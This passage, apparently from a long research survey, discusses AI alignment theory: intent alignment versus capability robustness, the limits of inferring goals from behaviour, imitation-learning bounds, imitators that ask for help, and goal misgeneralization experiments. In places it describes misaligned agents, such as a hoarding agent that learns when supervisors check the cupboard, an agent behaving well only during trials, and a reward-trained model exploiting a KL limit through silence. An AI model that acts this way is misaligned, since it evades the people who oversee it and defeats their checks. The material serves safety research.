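Other researchers pointed out that this doesn't solve the problem, because the answer depends on what "perfect" means. If the observer assumes that agents never make mistakes, it will explain the paperclip agent's behaviour with a goal the agent achieves flawlessly, such as "acquire paperclips until someone shows you that people don't". Every agent then achieves its behavioural objective everywhere, so there can be no failures of capability robustness. If the observer allows for mistakes, it can infer the goal "do what people do" and count the hoarding as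 an error. But it then needs a way to tell an error from an unusual preference, which is what the dispute is about.

Limited data makes the problem worse for a real observer. If researchers watched the office agent only on days when the box was empty, they might conclude that its goal was to keep one full box in the cupboard. If it later bought a second and a third box, they would say it had become bad at pursuing that goal, even though it may never have had it. Demski, whose own proposal is described below, suggested separating robustness from the behavioural objective, and a commenter agreed because of cases like this. An agent that does badly at an inferred goal in a new situation may be incompetent, or it may not care about that goal.

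Another reader asked Hubinger how powerful an agent we should imagine when we judge its goal. A weak robot that wants to beat you at chess will look for good moves, while a much stronger one might realise that it could drug your tea. Hubinger amended his definition to refer to the optimal policy, so that intent alignment depends on what an agent would do if it pursued its goal perfectly. The imitator does well under this definition if the observer has identified its goal correctly, because perfectly imitating an office manager involves no hoarding. But an observer who wrongly infers that the agent is fond of paperclips will judge it by the most extreme consequences of a goal it doesn't have.

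### What counts as performing well

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, found two further problems in Hubinger's definitions. Capability robustness requires an agent to perform "well" off-distribution, and she could not tell what "well" meant. No-free-lunch theorems also show that no method succeeds in every possible situation, so no agent can perform well off-distribution unless there are limits on how unusual the new situations can be. Kosoy guessed that Hubinger had in mind an agent that keeps learning, or one that notices when it can't handle a situation and fails gracefully. The paperclip agent, as Xu and Hubinger describe it, does neither.

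Kosoy also offered a counterexample, in which an AI researcher with good motives is unwittingly building a powerful and dangerous AI. Hubinger claims that intent alignment and capability robustness together imply impact alignment. The researcher is intent aligned but is about to cause a catastrophe, so Hubinger's claim implies that he is not capability robust. Kosoy asked in what sense this was true, given that the researcher may be the most capable in the field.

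A defender of Hubinger could answer that capability robustness concerns how well an agent achieves its own goal, not how talented it is in general. The researcher wants AI to go well for people, and he will soon fail at that about as badly as anyone ever has. The same applies to the paperclip agent, whose goal is to act as people act. Filling the universe with paperclips is close to the worst possible failure at that goal.

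This answer preserves the implication but makes it circular. A driver who completes 9,999 trips safely and kills someone on the next has performed well by most measures, with a success rate of 99.99%. For Hubinger's implication to hold, "well" must mean well enough to avoid anything we would judge catastrophic. The implication then becomes that an agent with a good goal will do nothing terrible if it pursues the goal without doing anything terrible, which is true but gives a developer nothing to measure. "Capability" must also include knowing every fact needed to avoid disaster, and most people would hesitate to call the researcher's one gap in knowledge a lack of ability.

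### Looking for the goal inside the agent

Abram Demski, another safety researcher, proposed a way to avoid the problem of inference. He defined an agent as intent aligned if perfect pursuit of its internal objective would be good for people, whatever objective an observer might infer. He also suggested replacing capability robustness with "inner robustness", meaning that the agent keeps pursuing its internal objective effectively when conditions change. If the paperclip agent contains a component that scores plans by how closely they match what a person would do, the agent's internal objective is imitation. The agent is then intent aligned but lacks inner robustness, which is essentially what Xu and Hubinger wanted to say.

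However, an agent may contain no such component. Hubinger uses "objective" in this internal sense only for systems that explicitly search for plans and score them. One commenter on Demski's proposal noted that if acting on purpose required such an objective, people might not count as acting on purpose, since human goals seem to be a mixture of habits and partly competing aims. Demski answered that behavioural objectives make a similar assumption, because they also summarise everything an agent does as the pursuit of a single function. Both definitions do simplify, but his also requires the function to exist somewhere in the machine.

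Rohin Shah, who had defended myopic training against Ngo, doubted that real systems would contain internal objectives of this sort. He was willing to talk about "whatever the system is trying to do", as long as that didn't have to correspond to a simple formula or a particular artificial neuron. His phrase relies on the same imprecise word, "trying", that Christiano used.

Shah also doubted the division between the two kinds of robustness. He expected performance to improve smoothly as developers add computing power, data and larger models, with no clear line between gains in skill and improvements in goals. A network trained end to end to do what the office manager does need not store its aim ("do what she does") separately from its beliefs about her. It may just have a strong tendency to buy paperclips when it sees them for sale, and more training may weaken that tendency. There may be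 no answer to whether we should call the tendency a belief about the manager or a desire for paperclips.

He preferred to divide the work differently, saying that developers should first get the behaviour they want in training and then make sure the system behaves acceptably in every situation it is reasonably likely to meet. The paperclip error is a failure at the second task, and this approach doesn't require anyone to decide whether the agent's goal or its beliefs were at fault.

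One argument for keeping the division between capability and intent is that some failures clearly belong on one side. Some robots choose their movements by searching for a plan that scores well. In a new environment the search can become too hard, and the robot does badly by its own score. Its aim is written into the program, so only its capability has failed. A second argument, from Mikulik, is that a competent agent with the wrong aim is more dangerous than a confused one.

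The paperclip agent doesn't fit Mikulik's argument well. He pictured capability failures as an agent breaking down and achieving little, but this agent runs factories. It is incompetent only at judging people, and it acts on its misjudgments as efficiently as it would pursue a bad goal. Calling its error "a failure of capability robustness" therefore doesn't make it less dangerous.

### What behaviour can and cannot reveal

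The dispute over Hubinger's definition is partly about whether anyone can recover an agent's goal from its actions. Two mathematical papers on this question give opposite impressions because their assumptions about the agent's competence differ.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split an agent into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The reward function represents what the agent wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the agent's skill, biases and blind spots. The agent's behaviour is its policy, $\pi = p(R)$. An observer sees $\pi$ and wants to know $p$ and $R$.

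Their first theorem is that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to $\pi$. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces $\pi$. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal, even if the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation.

Suppose an agent's only choice is whether to make a paperclip or leave the wire alone, and it always makes the paperclip. Each row below explains this behavior perfectly. The first three apply Armstrong and Mindermann's standard constructions to this case, and the last is the agent that Xu and Hubinger had in mind.

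| Planner | Reward for making | Reward for leaving | What the agent is like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Wants paperclips and is good at getting them |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Dislikes paperclips and always acts against its own interests |
| Makes paperclips whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Wants nothing in particular |
| Takes the action that it thinks a person would take, and is wrong about people | 0 | 1 | Wants to match people and misjudges them |

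The planner in the top row considers only the immediate reward, so it is myopic. An observer can describe any agent as a flawless myopic one by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. Xu and Hubinger had already noted that every sequence of actions fits some myopic utility function, so knowing that an agent is myopic is never enough to guarantee that it is safe.

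Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists usually do, does not help. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given a program for the agent's policy, a few extra instructions yield any of the first three rows, so these are among the simplest explanations available. A realistic explanation has to contain much more, and a full one would have to give the size of every quirk in human planning. In one experiment they cite, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

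We cannot even use simplicity to determine whether the agent likes or dislikes what it pursues. If a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ explain the behaviour, then so does a planner that does the opposite, paired with the reward function $-R$. The second explanation is almost as simple, since it adds only a couple of minus signs.

The argument depends on choosing a "reasonable" programming language, because a program's length varies with the language, and nobody knows how to define "reasonable". Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex than the artificial ones, and they support this with qualitative arguments. They do not conclude that goals are unknowable, since people judge each other's goals and mistakes every day and often agree. They infer that people must share some assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational,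 and that people could not have learned these from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, and a machine would need some too.

The paperclip agent has to infer what the shopper wants from limited behavior, just as researchers have to infer what the agent wants. If the agent knew what people would do in every situation, it could copy them without asking why they do it. But it has seen only a little of what people do, so in a new situation it has to guess what they want. Researchers then have to work out the agent's intent from actions that are based on a misreading of people.

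Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reach a more hopeful result by assuming that the agent always acts optimally. Some ambiguity remains even then. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, never changes the best choice, which they compare to measuring money in dollars or cents. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes may also behave in any way. They call this ambiguity *representational* unidentifiability and regard it as mostly superficial. The more serious kind, *experimental* unidentifiability, arises when two different goals lead to the same behaviour in the environment the observer studied.

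Their remedy is to change the environment. If an experimenter can change it freely, two actions are enough to infer the agent's rewards. Suppose an agent could end up with no paperclips, a drawerful or a warehouseful. The experimenter first offers it these outcomes in pairs, finds that it likes the warehouseful most and having none least, and sets those rewards at 1 and 0. To find the reward for the drawerful, the experimenter then offers a choice between a certain drawerful and a gamble that gives a warehouseful with probability $q$ and no paperclips otherwise.

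At $q = 0.5$ the agent takes the drawer, so the drawer is worth at least 0.5. At $q = 0.75$ it takes the gamble, so the drawer is worth at most 0.75. Each further question halves the interval, so ten questions in total determine the value to within a thousandth. The experimenter can test many outcomes in the same environment, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of $d/\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. For a thousand states and an error of a thousandth, the experimenter would need about thirty experiments, with ten to find the best state, ten to find the worst, and ten for the gambles.

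Amin and Singh admit that such power over an agent's world is unrealistic, so they also simulated an experimenter who could only move the walls of a maze. The agent moved around a ten-by-ten grid where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts to infer these values was off by more than 5 on at least one square.

In the paperclip test, the mistaken imitator believes that people want as many paperclips as possible. It therefore prefers the warehouse of paperclips to the drawer, and the drawer to none, and answers every question as a person with that goal would. The experimenter ends up with a precise and confident description of the wrong goal. Changing the agent's environment doesn't help, because its mistake is about people and stays with it in every environment.

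The correction test can succeed where the gambles fail because it changes the agent's evidence about people. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to it, however. Suppose the agent makes paperclips before it sees the records and stops afterwards. An observer can still describe it as a flawless agent whose goal is to make paperclips until it has read the records and to leave wire alone afterwards. Nobody would believe this description, because we assume that goals concern things in the world, such as paperclips or people, and don't change when someone reads a file. That is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. It seems very safe for office managers and somewhat less safe for neural networks whose training could have produced odd dispositions.

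A researcher who discussed this theorem in connection with Mikulik's two axes reached a similar conclusion. The theorem shows that one simple way of separating skill from goals fails without further assumptions, but observers usually have more information. They can retrain a system slightly or change its instructions and see whether the fault disappears.

### Mistakes, misalignment and the remedy

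A company building powerful AI has to classify failures even if the theory is unsettled. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match skilled people at a wide range of tasks. The first author is Rohin Shah, who doubted the line between the two kinds of robustness, and Mikulik is one of the many co-authors.

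They draw the line at knowledge. An AI system is *misaligned* if it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. It makes a *mistake* if a short sequence of its outputs directly causes harm and it did not know that those outputs would have harmful consequences which the developer did not intend. In their example, an AI that runs a power grid is unaware that a transmission line needs maintenance. It overloads the line, which burns out and causes a power cut. (Their two remaining categories are misuse, in which a person deliberately uses the system to do harm, and structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems.)

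The office imitator's unnecessary box is a mistake in this sense. The agent that converts the universe is harder to classify, because it doesn't know that it is doing anything unwelcome but produces a long sequence of outputs. Shah and colleagues also use "know" very broadly. They count a system as misaligned if training has given it an "instinctive" bias, or has taught it to believe honestly that its developers are wrong and that some harmful action is good. An agent that hears people object to the paperclips and concludes that they don't understand their own wishes would come close to this. In DeepMind's terms, the same agent could start by making a mistake and become misaligned as people keep objecting. The classification allows for such cases, since Shah and colleagues say that its categories overlap and do not cover everything.

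They sort failures in this way because different failures call for different remedies. For mistakes, Shah and colleagues list four:

- making the system more capable
- keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes
- using "shields", which verify that an action is safe
- deploying it in stages

For misalignment, they propose better oversight during training, and then security measures that treat the system like an employee who might be working against the company. They set mistakes aside for the rest of the paper because they think that ordinary safety engineering can deal with them and that severe harm is much less likely from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment.

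Their main support for this is that safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, although they concede that this is partly because they set such a high bar for "severe". The comparison with human mistakes is weaker than it looks. They also warn in the same paper that merely automating what people can already do, and running it at far greater scale and speed, could have results beyond anything people accomplish. That should apply to errors as well, whereas an office manager with a wrong idea about paperclips would fill only one cupboard before a colleague noticed.

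Greater capability makes the mistaken paperclip agent safer only if its judgment of people improves faster than its power grows. If it only becomes a better engineer, it will carry out the same misunderstanding more thoroughly. General improvements usually increase both engineering skill and knowledge of people. Suppose, with invented figures, that an upgrade halves the chance that an agent badly misjudges people but multiplies the damage from such a mistake by ten. The expected harm then rises fivefold. For an agent that simply wants paperclips, the same upgrade would raise the expected harm tenfold, because knowing more about people doesn't change its goal. Cohen and Hutter's argument about advanced imitators gives some reason to expect judgment to improve faster than power when an agent learns about people and engineering from the same data, but much less reason when it learned its engineering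 elsewhere.

The other remedies for mistakes depend less on the diagnosis. A rule that blocks any order above £50 until the manager approves it would stop both the imitator and the hoarder. A trial in ten offices before a release to 100,000 would too, unless the hoarder is far-sighted enough to behave well during the trial.

Either misdiagnosis can do harm, but treating a hoarder as merely mistaken is probably worse than treating a mistaken imitator as though it had a bad goal. Developers who make the first error will teach the hoarder more about people, which will help it predict what its supervisors will approve and when they will check the cupboard, without changing its goal of collecting paperclips. Those who make the second will lose time looking for a motive that isn't there, but their security measures will still limit what the imitator can do.

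## Mathematical results on imitators that guess wrong

Theorems about imitation compare what the imitator does with what the demonstrator would have done, so using them doesn't require settling the dispute over goals and beliefs. They help us work out how far a small error can grow and whether it is possible to build an imitator that does nothing drastic while it is unsure.

### How one mistake becomes many

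The simplest way to train an imitator is behaviour cloning. The trainer records a demonstrator, and the imitator learns to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a limit that Ross and Bagnell had already proved on how badly this can go. Suppose that a task lasts $T$ steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the imitator errs at a rate $\varepsilon$ in the situations that the *demonstrator* gets into. If $J$ is the expected total cost, then

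$$J(\text{imitator}) \le J(\text{demonstrator}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the extra cost is at most 100² × 0.001 = 10. The bound is 10 rather than 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 because errors can build on one another, as they did with the office's extra boxes.

Some tasks reach the limit. Suppose all the errors fall on the first step, which the imitator gets wrong one time in ten. Its average error rate over 100 steps is then 0.001. If a wrong first step ruins the whole task, the expected number of ruined steps is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the same risk is spread evenly over the steps, and the first mistake ruins that step and every later one, the expected number is about 4.9.

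Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"). The trainer lets the imitator act, and the demonstrator writes down what they would have done in each situation the imitator got into. The trainer adds these answers to the record, retrains the imitator and repeats the process. In the office example, the manager would look at a cupboard with two full boxes and write "buy nothing".

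Let $\varepsilon$ now be the error rate in the situations that the *imitator* gets into. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. The bound becomes

$$J(\text{imitator}) \le J(\text{demonstrator}) + uT\varepsilon$$

With $u = 1$, the earlier example gives 0.1. For DAgger itself, the theorem adds a term that does not grow with $T$ and requires a number of training rounds roughly proportional to $uT$. It also assumes that at least one policy would have done well across all the situations that came up during training.

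The improvement therefore depends on $u$, which measures how hard it would be for the demonstrator to recover from a mistake. The value is small for an unnecessary box of paperclips that the manager can return. If one wrong action ruins everything that follows, $u$ is as large as $T$, and the bound returns to 10. DAgger also requires the imitator to make mistakes so that the demonstrator can correct them. Ross and colleagues tested it on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., where a crash does no real harm, and it did better than earlier methods. Cohen and Hutter observed in their 2021 paper that all earlier formal work on imitation assumed that the world restarts, as when a driving agent gets a new car after every crash.

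Researchers long took these results to mean that plain copying needs a number of demonstrations that grows with the square of the task's length. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that this is often too pessimistic. They studied imitators that train on the logarithmic loss, which penalises an imitator more the less probability it gave to what the demonstrator actually did. Developers already train language models this way. Suppose that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, and that one of the imitator's $|\Pi|$ candidate policies is exactly the demonstrator's. If $J$ now stands for expected total reward, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

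$$J(\text{demonstrator}) - J(\text{imitator}) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded runs and $R$ is the largest total reward a run can give. The length of the task does not appear. If each of $T$ steps can earn up to 1, then $R = T$, and the loss grows in proportion to $T$ rather than $T^2$, provided that longer tasks don't also need more candidate policies. For a task of 100 steps, a million candidates and 95% confidence, about 14,000 recorded runs guarantee an expected loss of at most 1.

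The proof is based on the first step at which the imitator and the demonstrator would differ. Until then they are in the same situations, so the chance that they ever differ is the same whichever is in control. Once they differ, the loss is at most $R$. This is consistent with the older bound, since a 10% chance of ever differing over 100 steps can still mean an expected loss of 10. Foster and colleagues added a proof that more data reduces the chance of ever differing about as fast as people had thought it reduced the error rate on a single step.

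However, the squared dependence returns if the demonstrator sometimes varies their choices at random, as people do. Foster and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this dependence in general, even with corrections from the demonstrator. They added that corrections probably do help in practice, and that the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to capture the benefit.

All these bounds assume that the imitator works in the same environment as the demonstrator and that the record contains complete runs. The office imitator, whose record contained only empty boxes, had $T^2\varepsilon = 0$ and still went wrong when the box was full. The bounds limit how far an imitator can go wrong through its own errors, but they do not cover situations missing from the record or changes in the world, which are the cases that capability robustness is about.

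### A slightly wrong model of people

Some imitators copy what people do, and others first infer what people want. Inferring wants requires a model of how people act on them, and such models are always somewhat wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how much these errors matter. In its setting, a few unknown numbers $\theta$ describe what a person wants, and the learner picks the $\theta$ that makes the person's recorded actions most likely under its model.

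The first theorem applies to any task with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any model, any record and any margin of error, however small, a possible person exists who differs from the model by less than that margin in every situation, but for whom the learner's squared error in $\theta$ is more than half the largest possible. The difference between person and model is measured by the *KL divergence*, which is the average evidence that each of the person's actions gives against the model.

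The proof constructs a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, except for an odd preference for the precise actions in the record. The preference covers such a narrow range of actions that it hardly changes the person's overall behaviour, but the learner sees only those actions. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, since the person's quirks would have to match the record perfectly.

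Their second theorem rules out such cases by assuming that the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in $\theta$, with a constant $c$, for both the person and the model. Roughly, this means that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. If $\tilde\theta$ is the learner's estimate and $\theta^*$ the truth, then on average

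$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c} \times (\text{average KL divergence between person and model})$$

Under this assumption, a better model of people guarantees a tighter limit on the error. Hong and colleagues tested this on a game in which players land a spacecraft and the learner infers where they are trying to land. The ten human players tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. The learner's estimates improved as its model came closer to how the players flew, and no small error in the model produced a terrible estimate. However, the assumption can fail even in a simple navigation task that Hong and colleagues describe.

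The second theorem also bounds only the error in $\theta$, not the harm a machine could do by acting on a wrong $\theta$. Hong and colleagues chose this measure because some environments amplify small disagreements about rewards, so they could not bound the harm in general without knowing where the machine will act. An agent powerful enough to rearrange the world could create such an environment itself.

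An imitator can also use the wrong kind of model, such as one that treats a short-sighted person as far-sighted. In one example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person on a grid looks only a few steps ahead and heads for a nearby reward because they cannot see a more distant one. A learner that assumes the person can see both concludes that the nearby reward is not much worse. In the office, a manager who never plans past Friday might buy small, expensive boxes of paperclips, and the imitator could conclude that she likes small boxes. Here the demonstrator is the myopic one, which makes her preferences harder to infer.

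### An imitator that asks when its hypotheses disagree

Cohen and Hutter, with Neel Nanda, designed their 2021 imitator for a world that never restarts. At each step it does the following.

1. It has a list of hypotheses about the demonstrator, each with a weight. The weights change only when the demonstrator acts, because the imitator's own actions are no evidence about her.
2. It ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all those above it. The designer chooses $\alpha$, and a smaller $\alpha$ keeps more hypotheses.
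3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the remaining hypotheses gives to that action.
4. It takes each action with that lowest probability. These probabilities add up to less than 1 if the hypotheses disagree, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator, who then chooses the action.

The office imitator gave a weight of 0.25 to "buys when the box is empty" and 0.75 to "buys whenever possible". If $\alpha$ is 0.01, both hypotheses remain under consideration. They make the same prediction when the box is empty, so the imitator acts without asking in that case.

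When the box is full, the first hypothesis gives buying a probability of 0.05 and not buying 0.95, while the second, "buys whenever possible", gives the reverse. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that either hypothesis gives it, which is 0.05 for both actions, and asks the manager with the remaining probability of 0.90. If the manager answers by buying nothing, "buys whenever possible" loses weight as before but stays above the threshold. After a second such answer, its weight falls to 0.008, and the imitator drops the hypothesis and stops asking.

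On the first full morning, the chance of a purchase is 0.05 from the imitator plus 0.90 × 0.05 from the manager, or 9.5% in total. The original imitator would certainly have bought. In general, as long as the true hypothesis stays on the list, no action can become more than twice as likely as it would have been with the demonstrator in charge, so an action she would never take has zero probability.

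With probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, the true hypothesis is never excluded, where $w$ is its starting weight. In the office example, this bound is 1 − 0.01/0.25 = 96%. If the true hypothesis had a starting weight of one in a million, an $\alpha$ of 0.01 would have excluded it immediately, and the imitator would have filled the cupboard without asking anyone. So $\alpha$ has to be well below $w$, which the designer does not know.

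A small $\alpha$ can lead to more questions. Let $\theta_t$ now stand for the probability of asking at step $t$, and $|A|$ for the number of possible actions. Cohen and Hutter proved that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \theta_t^3\right] \le \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

The imitator may keep asking forever, but less and less often. The bound is very loose. In the office example it is 216 million, although two answers were enough.

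They also tested the imitator on a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator started with about half a million hypotheses and an $\alpha$ of $10^{-14}$. Over twenty runs of 32,768 steps, it queried the agent about 487 times per run, and no client left. A client wanted a restaurant on three of every eight steps, so the imitator queried the agent on about 4% of the steps that required a choice.

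Another theorem covers whole sequences of events. Suppose that something bad would happen within $t$ steps with probability $p$ if the demonstrator were in charge. Write $s$ for the right-hand side of the bound on questions, and let $x = (t^2 s/27p)^{1/3}$. If it makes no difference to the world who chose an action, then the probability that the bad event happens under the imitator, with the true hypothesis staying in throughout, is at most

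$$\frac{t^2 s}{27\,\big(\log x - \log\log(1+x)\big)^3}$$

The bound goes to zero as $p$ does, but extremely slowly. With the office's numbers and 100 steps, the bound is below 1 only if $p$ is less than about $10^{-5600}$. The theorem shows that the guarantee exists in principle, but the limit on each action is far more useful.

All these results assume that the true hypothesis is on the imitator's list, which Cohen and Hutter acknowledge is often unrealistic. Suppose the office imitator's only two hypotheses were "buys whenever possible" and "buys whenever the shop is open". On a morning with a full box and an open shop, both predict a purchase, so the imitator buys without asking, even though both hypotheses are wrong. The method also needs a demonstrator who is always available and enough computing power to track every hypothesis, and nobody has enough for a realistic list.

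### Staying close to an imitator

Developers usually keep a reward-trained language model close to the original predictor of human text by limiting the model's KL divergence from the predictor, which grows when the model often does things the predictor would rarely do. They expect that an agent close to a good imitator cannot do anything very inhuman.

Cohen and colleagues' *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* explains why this can fail. Suppose a person never presses a certain button, but a cautious imitator can't be sure of this and gives pressing it a probability of one in a thousand. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

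Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis and gives shorter ones more weight. For every sensible hypothesis, there is another that matches it until some event $E$ first happens, then switches to getting as much reward as possible. Any data from before $E$ fits both equally well. In the office, the second hypothesis might be "orders as the manager does until the office first moves building, then orders without limit". If it takes 20 more bits to write down, it has about a millionth of the first one's weight, however long the record is. When the office moves, the agent can adopt the second hypothesis, which adds a one-time divergence of about 20 bits, or 14 nats (the same unit with natural logarithms).

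More precisely, let $\xi$ be the imitator, $U$ the agent's measure of success and $v$ any level of success below the best attainable. When an unprecedented event $E$ occurs, there is a policy $\pi$ that does better than $v$ with

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi) < \frac{d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h))}{\log 2}$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that describes something, $h$ is the history, and $d$ is a small constant. The bound on switching is low if the event and the measure of success are simple to describe. The person's own habits don't appear in the bound, so it holds even if they would never behave this way. More data helps very little, because it only uses up the simplest events, and new simple ones keep happening. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unfamiliar road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

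Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which Mixtral, an open language model, played a student. An agent played the teacher and was rewarded when the student's replies sounded positive. Its total divergence from Mixtral over a conversation was limited to 10 or 20 nats. The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received half the full reward. Under the 20-nat limit, it used much of the allowed divergence in its first few turns, after which staying silent added almost none. Ten nats correspond to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and the researchers doubt that a teacher keeps ignoring a student in even that share of real conversations.

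The resulting behaviour was rude rather than dangerous, and the experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is simple, but not because it earns the most reward, so the experiment did not test the claim that reward-maximising behaviour is simple. The ideal imitator in the theorem is also very different from a real language model. Still, the experiment shows that a fairly tight limit allowed behaviour that nobody had demonstrated. The agent had no discount factor, so it could accept an early loss for a later advantage. A myopic agent would have less reason to do so, but it could still choose a strange action that had an immediate benefit.

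Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing the ordinary imitator with the one that asks for help. As long as the true hypothesis stays on its list, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. An agent's divergence from the demonstrator is therefore no greater than its divergence from this imitator. But sometimes no agent is close enough to the imitator, and the system then has to stop or ask for help. Nobody has found a practical way to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model. Combining several models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible. They also expect the limit on divergence to hold back the most capable systems.

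### When mistakes are irreversible

Most learning theory allows any number of mistakes as long as the average loss shrinks. This is no comfort if one mistake can be final. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe on each step has only a 37% chance of getting through a thousand steps. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore judge an agent by the *product* of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own. (Their mentor has the same role as a demonstrator who answers questions.)

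The first theorem shows that if the share of steps on which an agent asks its mentor for help approaches zero as the number of steps $T$ grows, the agent's worst-case expected regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the mentor is safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent can't use an answer from one section to infer the correct action in another.

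With a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, the agent has to guess on at least about 900,000 steps and gets about half of those guesses wrong. If each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, the agent's chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000.

To get a positive result, Plaut and colleagues add two assumptions. The mentor's policy must come from a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense, and what is safe in one situation must be nearly safe in similar ones. If $x$ and $x'$ are two situations, $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, and $\mu_t(x,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action $a$ in situation $x$ at step $t$, then

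$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

for some constant $L$. Their algorithm gives more weight to candidate policies that have matched the mentor's answers, and usually follows one of them. It asks at random now and then, and also whenever the mentor has never recommended the proposed action in a similar enough situation. The office imitator would ask on its first full morning, because she had only ever bought paperclips when the box was empty.

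If $n$ numbers describe each situation, the regret shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, while the number of questions grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. The table shows these rates for a million steps, without the constants and logarithmic factors that would make most of the figures worse.

| Numbers describing a situation | Regret | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 250,000 |
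| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 |

With ten numbers, the guarantee is weak even though the agent asks on most steps. These are worst-case rates, and an agent in an orderly office might need to ask far fewer questions. The algorithm also needs a lot of computation, because it updates a weight for every candidate policy and there can be an enormous number of them.

The assumption about similar situations is the hardest to check. If the imitator's description of a morning included the date and the weather but not whether the box was full, the imitator couldn't tell a morning with a full box from one with an empty box, and it would buy without asking. Plaut and colleagues note that their algorithm needs only some measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, and that researchers have many ways to measure this. But the measure has to reflect any detail that would have changed the mentor's decision.

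*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) applies the same approach to settings where actions can change the world permanently. The agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm in familiar states and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. It can also aim to limit total irreversible damage rather than the chance of a single catastrophe. In 2026, Sarah Liaw and Benjamin Plaut published a result for agents with nobody to ask. Their agent can fall back on a safe action, such as doing nothing, and eventually performs as well as possible, but the result requires stronger assumptions than those for agents with a mentor.

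None of these guarantees comes from myopia. The bounds on error growth add up losses over the whole task, and the methods that ask for help rely on the mentor's answers for safety. A myopic agent could still use Cohen and Hutter's method. The earlier myopic imitator didn't ask questions because its objective gave it no reason to, but under their method the designer's rule makes the imitator ask whenever its hypotheses disagree, whatever its objective.

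The theorems assume that the agent follows the rule. A far-sighted agent with its own goal might avoid a question because the answer would restrict it later. Myopia would remove that motive, making the agent more likely to follow the rule.

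## Controlled experiments on short-horizon training and on failures of skill

An experimenter who has trained an agent can rerun the experiment with one detail changed, which nobody can do with a thought experiment. The experimenter also knows which reward the agent trained on, and this settles at least one of the points in dispute over the paperclip agent.

### An agent that ignores the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only way to score. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't memorise them, but in training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

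For the test, the researchers placed the coin at random. The agent still dodged the enemies and reached the end of the level, but it generally ran past the coin. The maze with red doors that Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019 was imaginary, and Langosco and colleagues present their experiments as the first empirical demonstrations of this kind of failure. They call it *goal misgeneralization* and contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

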